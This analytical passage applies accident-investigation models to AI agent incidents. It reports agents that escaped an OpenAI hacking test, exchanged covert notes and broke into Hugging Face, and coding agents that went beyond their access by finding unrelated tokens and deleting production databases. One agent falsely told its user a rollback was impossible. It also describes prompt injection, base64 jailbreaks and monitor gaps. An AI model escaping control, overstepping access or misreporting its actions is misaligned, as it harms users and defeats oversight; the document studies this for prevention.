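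Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote *Safety Differently*, objects that Reason's model treats an organisation as a machine made of separate parts. Investigators then look for a broken part, although disasters can grow out of small, ordinary decisions by people doing normal work. Dekker blames a Newtonian world view in which every effect needs an equal cause. Hopkins answers that this misreads Newton's third law and that nothing in Reason's model requires a large accident to have a large cause. Pulling a trigger, for example, takes little force but can kill someone. Investigators using the model also look beyond human error. If an operator misread a dial because the room was dark, they would ask about the lighting.

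Dekker also doubts the value of looking back at all, since the past doesn't fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators don't need to predict accidents. They need only find conditions whose absence would have prevented the accident at hand, and fix those that somebody can control. This reply seems too quick, because Hopkins also expects the fixes to make similar accidents less likely, which is a modest prediction. A ferry company that knows a bridge light would have saved the Herald still doesn't know how many future accidents the light will prevent, or whether a second officer would prevent more.

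Hopkins is mostly right about what Reason wrote, but many people know only the famous cheese drawing. Larouzee and Le Coze show that Reason published several more detailed diagrams in the 1990s, including one from 1995, which hardly anyone used, with feedback between levels of the organisation. The cheese drawing comes from a 2000 article for medical readers, and it doesn't mark which holes are active failures and which are latent conditions, although the text does. Larouzee and Le Coze find that the critics were responding to this version. In 2005 Thomas Perneger tested health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only about half understood the arrow through the holes as a path toward an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. So Leveson and Dekker may describe fairly well what some users take from the drawing, even where they misdescribe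 the theory.

Reason also had doubts, writing in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far. Other researchers later warned of a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where ordinary human error was the main cause.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a regulator, has to keep a process within a limit. To do that, it needs a way to act on the process, feedback about it and a reasonably accurate model of its state. Controllers form a hierarchy, with managers controlling operators and regulators controlling managers. An accident means that the hierarchy failed to enforce a limit, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

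On the Herald, the limit was that the ship must not sail with its doors open. The captain could enforce it by staying in port, but he had no feedback about the doors, and under the standing orders he assumed they were closed. The managers above him did have feedback, because captains had requested the lights, and they had the power to buy them but didn't. STAMP therefore distinguishes a controller who doesn't know about a problem from one who knows and doesn't act, while a drawing of holes would show both in the same way. The night-shift worker at the furniture shop has a third problem, because she gets the alert but has no authority to revoke the credential. A related procedure, STPA, looks for such gaps before a system goes into use.

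Hopkins considers STAMP very similar to Reason's approach, and in practice both lead investigators to the same managers. Some evidence suggests that STAMP leads people to look further than they otherwise would. Ebert and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank, which applied this kind of model to public information. Besides the misconfigured firewall, it identified flaws in management across the company. But Ebert and colleagues also stress that investigators find what they look for. An investigator who uses a model of organisational control will probably find faults in organisational control, so the richer explanation doesn't show that the resulting fixes prevent more breaches.

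### How far to trust the method

Both approaches usually start from an accident that has already happened, which invites hindsight bias: people who know the outcome judge it more foreseeable than it was. Hopkins accepts that this distorts decisions about blame but calls hindsight a virtue when the purpose is prevention, because it reveals what the people involved didn't know. This is a fair defence of investigating accidents, but it works less well when a company has to choose between repairs. The investigator reads the memo about indicator lights on its own, whereas before the accident it was one request among many.

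The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group, because investigators study firms that had accidents and rarely check how many firms with the same weaknesses had none. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms with a serious agent accident had given the agent too broad a credential. If 80 of 100 similar firms without an accident had done the same, the figure is no evidence that broad credentials raise the risk. If only 20 had, the odds of an accident are sixteen times as high with the broad credential. Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a case-control study. Ebert and colleagues describe both case-control studies and cohort studies, which follow a group of firms or workers over time. They report that studies of whole populations are still rare in cybersecurity.

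Comparing firms shows which differences between them matter, so it can easily miss a weakness that they all share. For example, if every ferry in a fleet lacks an indicator light, the missing light can't explain why one sank and the others didn't, but fitting the lights might still prevent the next accident. Tracing the mechanism of a single accident helps to find such shared weaknesses.

Investigators also have to agree on what they have found. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a coding scheme for aviation accidents based on Reason's theory. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Two coders can easily classify the same cause differently. One might put the Herald's missing deck officer under supervision and another under organisational influences.

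Researchers measure how consistently coders classify accidents by giving the same reports to several of them. Some agreement happens by chance. With two categories, two coders who each assign 80% of cases to the first at random will agree 68% of the time, so many studies use kappa, a statistic that corrects for this. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who devised HFACS, reported good agreement on aviation accidents, but Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version that the Australian military used for air traffic incidents and found agreement too low to rely on. Coders also tend to agree more easily on the four broad levels than on the detailed categories within them, and a company needs the detailed categories to choose a repair.

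Reason acknowledged that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and he never meant it as a testable scientific model. It's best to treat it as a guide to where to look. Accident research gives strong evidence that latent conditions exist and that people could have found many of them earlier, but much weaker evidence about how much each one adds to the risk.

### Applying the method to agents

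Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this tradition to agents and sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its training methods, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a malicious web page or a tool that gives the agent more access than it needs.
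- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent notices, how it interprets information, what it decides and how it carries the decision out.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and they arise from the other two groups. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already exists, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It might also write its own card form when a safer one was available, or build the right thing but leave out error handling. These errors would all produce a faulty payment page, but they need different fixes.

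Public reports rarely contain enough detail to tell such causes apart. Ezell and colleagues point out that the main AI incident databases depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. These leave out the agent's activity logs, including its reasoning, and the system's documentation. They also leave out details about the agent's tools, such as how it got access, whose credentials it used and what state the tool was in before and after.

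In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe the attack. But outsiders can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from a request by its user, or detected that the text was malicious and followed it anyway. Better labelling of sources might fix the first problem but not the second.

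Even a developer that wants to help may no longer have the records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it detected a violation of its policies. A latent condition can be much older than that. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging changes to each model version and to the software around it. A company that uses agents would need a similar log for its credentials, because a trace from last month won't show who granted an agent access two years ago.

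Their framework also loses part of what made the older methods useful. Two of the four levels in HFACS cover supervision and the organisation, whereas the three new groups deal mainly with the agent, its developer's design choices and its immediate surroundings. An investigator who used the new groups at the furniture shop would find the excessive access. But the investigator would need Reason or Leveson to prompt questions about who should have reviewed the credential and whether the night shift had the authority to revoke it.

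The comparison with human operators has several limits. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for behaviour that an investigator can observe, without assuming that a model has a mind like a person's. Models also fail in ways that people don't. For example, some refused a harmful request in plain English but complied when the same request was encoded in base64, a standard way of encoding text. Relying on an agent's explanation of its actions is also riskier than relying on a sailor's, though sailors can lie or forget too. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and training that penalises bad intentions in the reasoning can teach a model to hide them.

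A fault in training can also do harm on a larger scale than a tired crew member on one ship, because it affects every copy of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of its main models, flatter its users. The company suspected, but wasn't sure, that several changes which had looked good separately had caused the problem together. That explanation seems closer to the interactions Perrow described than to a gap in a single layer of defense.

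Agents are easier to investigate than people like the Herald's crew in one respect, because an investigator can rerun them. If the developer has kept the model version, settings and inputs, the investigator can run the agent again in a copy of the original environment, change one condition and see how often the failure recurs. Such a test could show how much a narrower credential would have helped, a kind of comparison that accident research usually lacks. The investigator would still have to talk to the staff to learn why nobody had narrowed the credential.

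## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The report gives dates for the agents' actions and for OpenAI's alerts and decisions, so readers can compare what the agents were doing with what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

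The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, also investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models.

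The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving one another notes on this server, even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

### What OpenAI noticed and when

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. | The news didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage in July. |
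| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board. | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The package server crashed under the agents' traffic, and an alert followed the next day. | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and replaced it. |
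| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart of the evaluations. | Agents reached the internet again within hours and had a new message board by the next day. |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert. | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which locked them out on 13 July. |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
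| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and said so publicly the next day. |

OpenAI nearly missed its own part in the break-in. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The alert two days later went off because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's internal systems, not because of anything at Hugging Face. The link became clear only when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

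### The conditions set beforehand

Many research workloads logged in to the package server with the same credential. OpenAI had issued it so that agents could download software, but they could also use it to post messages without exploiting a security flaw. Before the first note appeared, a trace would have shown only agents using a valid credential on a server they were allowed to use. The shared credential was therefore a class 1 cause, like the one at the furniture shop, and a review of the server's settings could have found it.

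OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents built their next message board without it. Wijk and colleagues explain that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough, because the server software isn't designed to keep its users apart. The underlying weakness was broader than that credential, since the agents OpenAI wanted to isolate all had access to a place where they could leave information for others to read.

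Another condition was that some of the test's tasks may have no solution, according to its creators. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the software flaw the agent has to use. An agent stuck on an impossible task looks much like one working on a hard task, at least at first, so this was also a class 1 cause. OpenAI could have found most of the suspect tasks by checking the results of earlier runs.

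The incident provides a comparison group, which accident investigations usually lack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. The same models worked on both groups of tasks in the same environment, which makes this better evidence than a list of weaknesses found after an accident. It doesn't prove that hopeless tasks caused the misbehaviour, because unsolved tasks probably also kept agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer.

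OpenAI had also left its production safeguards off. It had a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, since they would have blocked the test. But the monitors that read an agent's reasoning could have run, because a monitor can raise an alert without interfering with the task. OpenAI was already running such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and on many training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, acknowledges that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This was a coverage gap, a class 4 failure. Monitoring matters more in a hacking test, because the agents have fewer limits than usual and are instructed to break into something.

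It also seems to have been unclear who was responsible for this kind of event. OpenAI doesn't say so outright, but it says that the agents' behaviour didn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It has also promised to specify which teams must respond and who may stop a run, which suggests that staff lacked clear answers before. Unclear responsibility leaves nothing in an agent's trace, so it was a class 1 cause. Once there was an alert, it caused harm through a response failure, which was also class 4.

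The failure to respond in late May probably created another latent condition by July. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment and using tools in ways it hadn't intended. Rebuilding the server in July erased the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned, and nobody could have found this problem by inspecting the new server.

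### Why the alerts did not stop the tests

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. That is fair for 11 to 13 July, but the monitoring worked on 27 June. A tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network from the package server, but on-call staff then advised against stopping the run.

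This was a response failure, possibly caused by a class 2 problem. A network scan doesn't by itself show that agents in a hacking test have gone beyond the test, since they are supposed to hack. But the responders also knew that agents from supposedly separate runs were exchanging messages, which no ExploitGym task called for.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The staff may have assumed that the behaviour was part of the test, in which case they needed a clearer rule about where the test ended. They may have doubted that they could halt someone else's experiment, and needed a decision right, meaning recognised authority to stop it. Or the behaviour may have stopped alarming them after weeks without visible harm, as seal damage stopped alarming the shuttle engineers. If so, a clearer rule might not have helped much.

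The response on 5 July makes it less likely that staff were generally reluctant to act. That day, responders found the unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A crashed server with an intruder's account on it is a familiar kind of security incident, and staff presumably had a procedure for it but probably had none for agents leaving one another notes. The difference may be because nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with the notes, although two decisions are weak evidence for this.

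The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had dealt with it eight days earlier. In Leveson's terms, the people who could keep the tests switched off lacked feedback that others in the company had. This makes the restart on 7 July easier to understand, but the leaders did know that agents under test had taken administrator control of an internal server, and two days was a short time to work out why.

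The alert on 19 July was a class 3 failure because it came too late to prevent the harm. Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier. The response was also slow compared with the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

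Stopping the agents was also harder than deciding to stop them. The authority to stop agents is less useful if the person who holds it can't find everything that needs stopping. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI says it is still building a tool that can find and halt a given type of evaluation across the company.

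### What OpenAI's later tests show

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it had left off would have made a difference. In one experiment, it ran ExploitGym with its production setup, the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task was less than a hundredth of what it was with the lighter setup used for research models. In another experiment, OpenAI applied its auto-review system, which checks risky actions before they run, to records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

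OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. There was time for such a warning, since agents rebuilt the message board on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Even at that pace, a page a day ahead would have left enough time to act. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the detection and reaction times together would have been shorter than the escape time.

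These results count against the strong claim that no monitor could have caught the agents' behaviour, whatever it could read. The agents often described what they were doing in plain words. One wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party and that this was "potentially outside intended scope", which a legitimate run of the test would be unlikely to contain. A monitor that read the reasoning could therefore have distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones, and the limit that Ferrando and others proved didn't apply to it, but nobody had switched that monitor on.

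The harmful behaviour wasn't rare either, so false alarms might have been manageable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Suppose that in 30,000 runs, a monitor caught 99% of those that joined the board and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 1,190 true alerts and 290 false ones. About four in five alerts would be real, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the earlier example, where 100 in a million actions were harmful.

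OpenAI's figures warrant caution. The company tested its own products and calls the experiments on auto-review and one version of the production setup preliminary. It doesn't give the number of runs, the rate at which models compromised infrastructure under the lighter setup or the monitor's false-alarm rate. While investigating, it also used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitor should do well on that incident but may do worse on a different one.

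The hundredfold drop is also weak evidence about monitors and better evidence for controls set at design time, because most of the production setup in that experiment acts before an agent takes a step. Even with a hundredfold drop, about seven of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack would remain. Seven might have been enough, since agents passed discoveries to one another, or they might never have found one another. The published results don't show which is more likely.

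A more serious gap is that the later tests cover the missing monitor but not the earlier alert. OpenAI claims the monitor would have given a little more than a day of extra warning. The alert on 27 June came fourteen days before the break-in, and the observation in late May came about six weeks before it. If paged on 9 July, the security team would have learned that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but staff had already learned much the same in May and June. The agents' written reasoning might have made the danger more obvious, and OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out the danger. But testing a monitor cannot show that the people on call would have stopped the run.

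### What the published accounts leave out

The independent investigation can't fill this gap because it wasn't meant to. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, working on seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues list the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs as out of scope. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the observation in late May. That period includes the 27 June alert, but nearly all the records the researchers read date from 7 July or later.

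Their findings about the organisation are therefore few. They confirm that many agents had impossible tasks by accident and report, based on OpenAI's account, that it paused some evaluations after the outage and then approved the restart. They don't say who approved it or what that person knew. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They also say that they made some drafting and editing choices to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but that they stand by their conclusions.

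Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, whose models escaped, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators got the fuller set of records only on their last visit and couldn't run the research model. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting anyone in, which seems right, but their criticism matters most for the decisions made by OpenAI's staff, because the public has only the company's account of them.

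OpenAI's account of the incident omits important details. Forlini points out that the company's report doesn't include the exact prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The companion post does quote several messages, and Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw. Neither source gives the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June. OpenAI's two documents, published on the same day, also judge the missed signs differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

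The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces. Published traces would let outsiders check OpenAI's claim about its monitor. They wouldn't show why the on-call staff let the run continue, because that conversation was between people, but internal messages and incident notes might. Fifteen US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena.

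## Agents that deleted production data with valid credentials

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. Agents doing ordinary work have also caused serious losses, with no attacker involved, because they had access to credentials that allowed the harmful action. Usually only the victim has published a detailed account, but after the loss of a car rental database in April 2026, the hosting company published one too.

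### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on.

The first-hand accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at the hosting company, Railway. Both say that Railway hosted the database and that the agent used a Railway token. Some retellings get basic facts wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent used a key to Amazon's cloud, and *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor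 as the hosting company's product.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

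When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it after the event in answer to an accusation.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He says that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest path through Railway's setup produced a token for the whole account.

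Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent's request went through an older route that deleted volumes immediately. PocketOS also lost its backups because, according to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The most recent other copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

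Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. Abdelwahab explains that deleting through the old route had made backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. Most of the outage therefore seems to have come from not knowing that a good copy existed, or not reaching someone who knew.

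Another Railway customer, who had erased data inside a database, asked for the same recovery but was less fortunate. The reply in the support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's snapshot protects against the deletion of a whole volume. PocketOS got its data back partly because its agent had deleted one.

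### What would have saved PocketOS

A monitor that blocks destructive commands would probably have stopped the deletion if it had read the whole request. The agent used a general program for sending web requests, so a filter that looked only for familiar file-deletion commands might have missed it. But the request contained the word "volumeDelete", and a monitor doesn't need to identify the live volume to require a person's approval before any volume is deleted. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against this kind of call. Neither statement explains why the guardrails didn't work, so it isn't clear whether a monitor misjudged the call (class 2) or never checked it (class 4).

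Crane also wanted Railway to require confirmation before a deletion, using a prompt the agent couldn't answer itself, such as a text message to a person. Programmers on Hacker News objected that the agent would have answered yes, which is a good objection only to a prompt the agent can answer. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the older route. The delay protects the data even if the agent would have confirmed the deletion.

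A narrower credential could also have prevented the deletion, depending on how it was restricted. Most of the tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where they can be used but not what they can do there. A token confined to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But PocketOS may have needed a production token to manage the domains of its live service, and that token might still have allowed the deletion. The safest token would have allowed only changes to domains. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this specific only for outside applications that a customer authorises through a login.

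An ordinary backup test might not have revealed the problem. If PocketOS had restored the previous night's copy to a new database while the volume still existed, the test would have passed, because the copy was usable until the volume was deleted. To find the weakness, someone had to ask what would be left without the volume, or read the line in Railway's documentation that says wiping a volume deletes its backups. A daily copy kept elsewhere would have reduced the apparent loss from three months of data to a day, although the rental firms would still have faced disruption on Saturday morning.

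The broad token and the backups stored beside the data were class 1 causes, and both existed before the agent started its task. *9 seconds*, an accident report by the former financial regulator mhsu2112 that tries to follow the style of air crash reports, makes the same point. A person, a script or a thief with the same token could have sent the same request. mhsu2112 relied on public documents and wrote the report with help from AI models, so it adds little new evidence about the events, but it is right to separate the agent's act from the conditions that made it possible.

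### Replit, Kiro and a misleading command

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, as Danilchenko recounts in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*. Nobody is supposed to change the system during a code freeze, but this one was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. Lemkin accused the agent of trying to cover up what it had done, according to Gil (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The agent told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit afterwards began to separate development databases from production ones.

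An outage involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, caused no reported loss of data. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

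A deletion in July 2026 is harder for a monitor to catch, because the command didn't look dangerous. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command from the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.

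Prisma can make the comparison using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions that didn't include two of the tables. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and reported it. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild parts of the site.

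| Case | Blocking monitor | Narrower credential | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably, with a rule against any change to the live database during the freeze | Yes, if the agent could change only a development copy | Mostly, since the rollback worked once Lemkin tried it |
| Kiro | Perhaps, but engineers also recreate environments on purpose | Yes, by Amazon's account | Probably not, since the reported harm was downtime |
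| Claude Opus 5 | Not by looking for deletion commands | Yes, if it could only read the live database | Mostly, if the copy was recent and complete |

A monitor could have caught the Opus 5 command only if it had information showing that Prisma empties its shadow database and that this address belonged to the live site. A human reviewer could easily have approved it too. If the credential had been read-only, the database would have rejected the change regardless of the command's name.

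The column on credentials makes limiting them look better than it should, because hindsight shows which permission to remove. The Opus 5 agent was supposed to repair the database's structure, which it couldn't have done on the live site with read-only access. The developer would have had to give it a test database and apply the finished changes himself. That takes more work, and someone has to do it before knowing whether the agent will make a mistake.

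### The argument over blame

People who blame access design argue that an agent can't delete what its credentials don't let it delete, and that database permissions are more reliable than any instruction to a model. The Daily WTF, a website about programming failures, argues that the correct protection was a properly limited key, stored safely. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and calls such cases "tool failures". His post, written for Prisma, promotes a new version of the company's toolkit, but that version's removal of the shadow database is a real fix.

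The opposing argument focuses on how the agent used its access. Crane had not given the agent the domain token for its task. The agent searched unrelated files, found the token and used it to delete data without checking what the data was. A competent engineer with the same token would normally have asked first. Cooper called the PocketOS agent a "rogue customer AI", though he acknowledged that the older route lacked the delay.

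Those statements reflect each party's interests as well as the evidence. Railway's chief executive blamed the customer's agent, Amazon blamed the permissions around its agent, and Crane blamed Cursor and Railway but said little about his own backups. Deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 provide better evidence because the model's role can be roughly examined separately from the role of its access.

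OpenAI had published a warning before the release. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, quotes the company's system card, the document that reports a model's test results. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users intended, and too likely to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. In one case, a user asked it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, and when it couldn't find them, it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. In another, it couldn't read some cloud files, so it searched a hidden cache for credentials and used them without permission, much as the PocketOS agent did.

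Vaughan (2026) says in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion by Sol happened in full-access mode, without Codex's sandbox or approval steps. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), is more cautious. He says the deletions "most commonly" occurred when the user had turned on full access without the sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real one by mistake.

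So the danger depended on how readily the model took actions nobody had asked for and, it seems, on how much access it had. Removing either the unrequested action or the access would have prevented the loss. Suppose an agent attempts an unwanted deletion once in 100,000 tasks, and a company runs 200 tasks a day with credentials that let every attempt succeed. The chance of at least one deletion in a year is about 52%. It falls to about 7% with a model that makes a tenth as many attempts, or with the old model and credentials that block nine attempts in ten. Doing both lowers it to about 0.7%.

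This calculation assumes that a refusal ends the attempt. The PocketOS agent and Sol both looked for other credentials after running into an access problem, so a narrow credential may protect less if there is a broad one in a nearby file. The model's judgement therefore matters even to someone who relies on permissions, and a company has to check every key the agent can find, not just the one it was given.

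The two sides still disagree about who should pay and who should fix the problem. Customers can't retrain Claude, and Anthropic can't see which tokens they have left in files. The quickest fixes for PocketOS were to remove the token and keep a copy of the data elsewhere. Railway could protect many customers at once by changing the older route, and it did so within days.

### What the cases leave out

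One widely reported deletion may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality television series after the production company, Mastiff, gave it access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, disputed this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. The investigation's evidence is not public. TV4 did confirm that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again, and the launch moved from November into 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted it.

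The PocketOS accounts also have gaps. Crane published the agent's command and its later explanation, but not the full trace or the instructions he had given it. He doesn't say why his latest independent backup was three months old. He says Cooper replied soon after the deletion, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when Railway's leaders understood the problem. Railway doesn't explain why it took so long to tell him about the disaster backups. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article includes no reply from either. Amazon hasn't published Kiro's trace, which would show what the engineer asked for and whether anyone approved the deletion.

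As in most accident investigations, the largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Railway hasn't said how many customers keep account-wide tokens where an agent could read them. If only fifty do, the PocketOS deletion suggests a serious danger to each of them, but if fifty thousand do, the risk to any one customer may be small, though still worth removing when the fix is easy. Public reports can't supply the comparison, because a deletion attracts attention (Crane's post had 6.8 million views within days) while nobody posts about an agent that finds a powerful token and ignores it.

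The reports about GPT-5.6 have the same problem. Sottiaux says OpenAI investigated "a handful" of them. Suppose there were five, all from people working without a sandbox. If half of all use were unsandboxed and the sandbox made no difference, all five reports would come from unsandboxed use about 3% of the time, so the pattern would be fair evidence that the sandbox helps. If 90% of use were unsandboxed, this would happen about 59% of the time and would be very weak evidence. Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the share of use that was unsandboxed, but OpenAI could work it out from its own records.

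## Surveys and scans of how companies deploy agents

Researchers have tried to find out how common broad tokens and unenforced rules are, which can't be judged from a few well-known deletions. They have collected public reports of agent incidents, asked developers and security staff about their own companies, and scanned the software that agents use.

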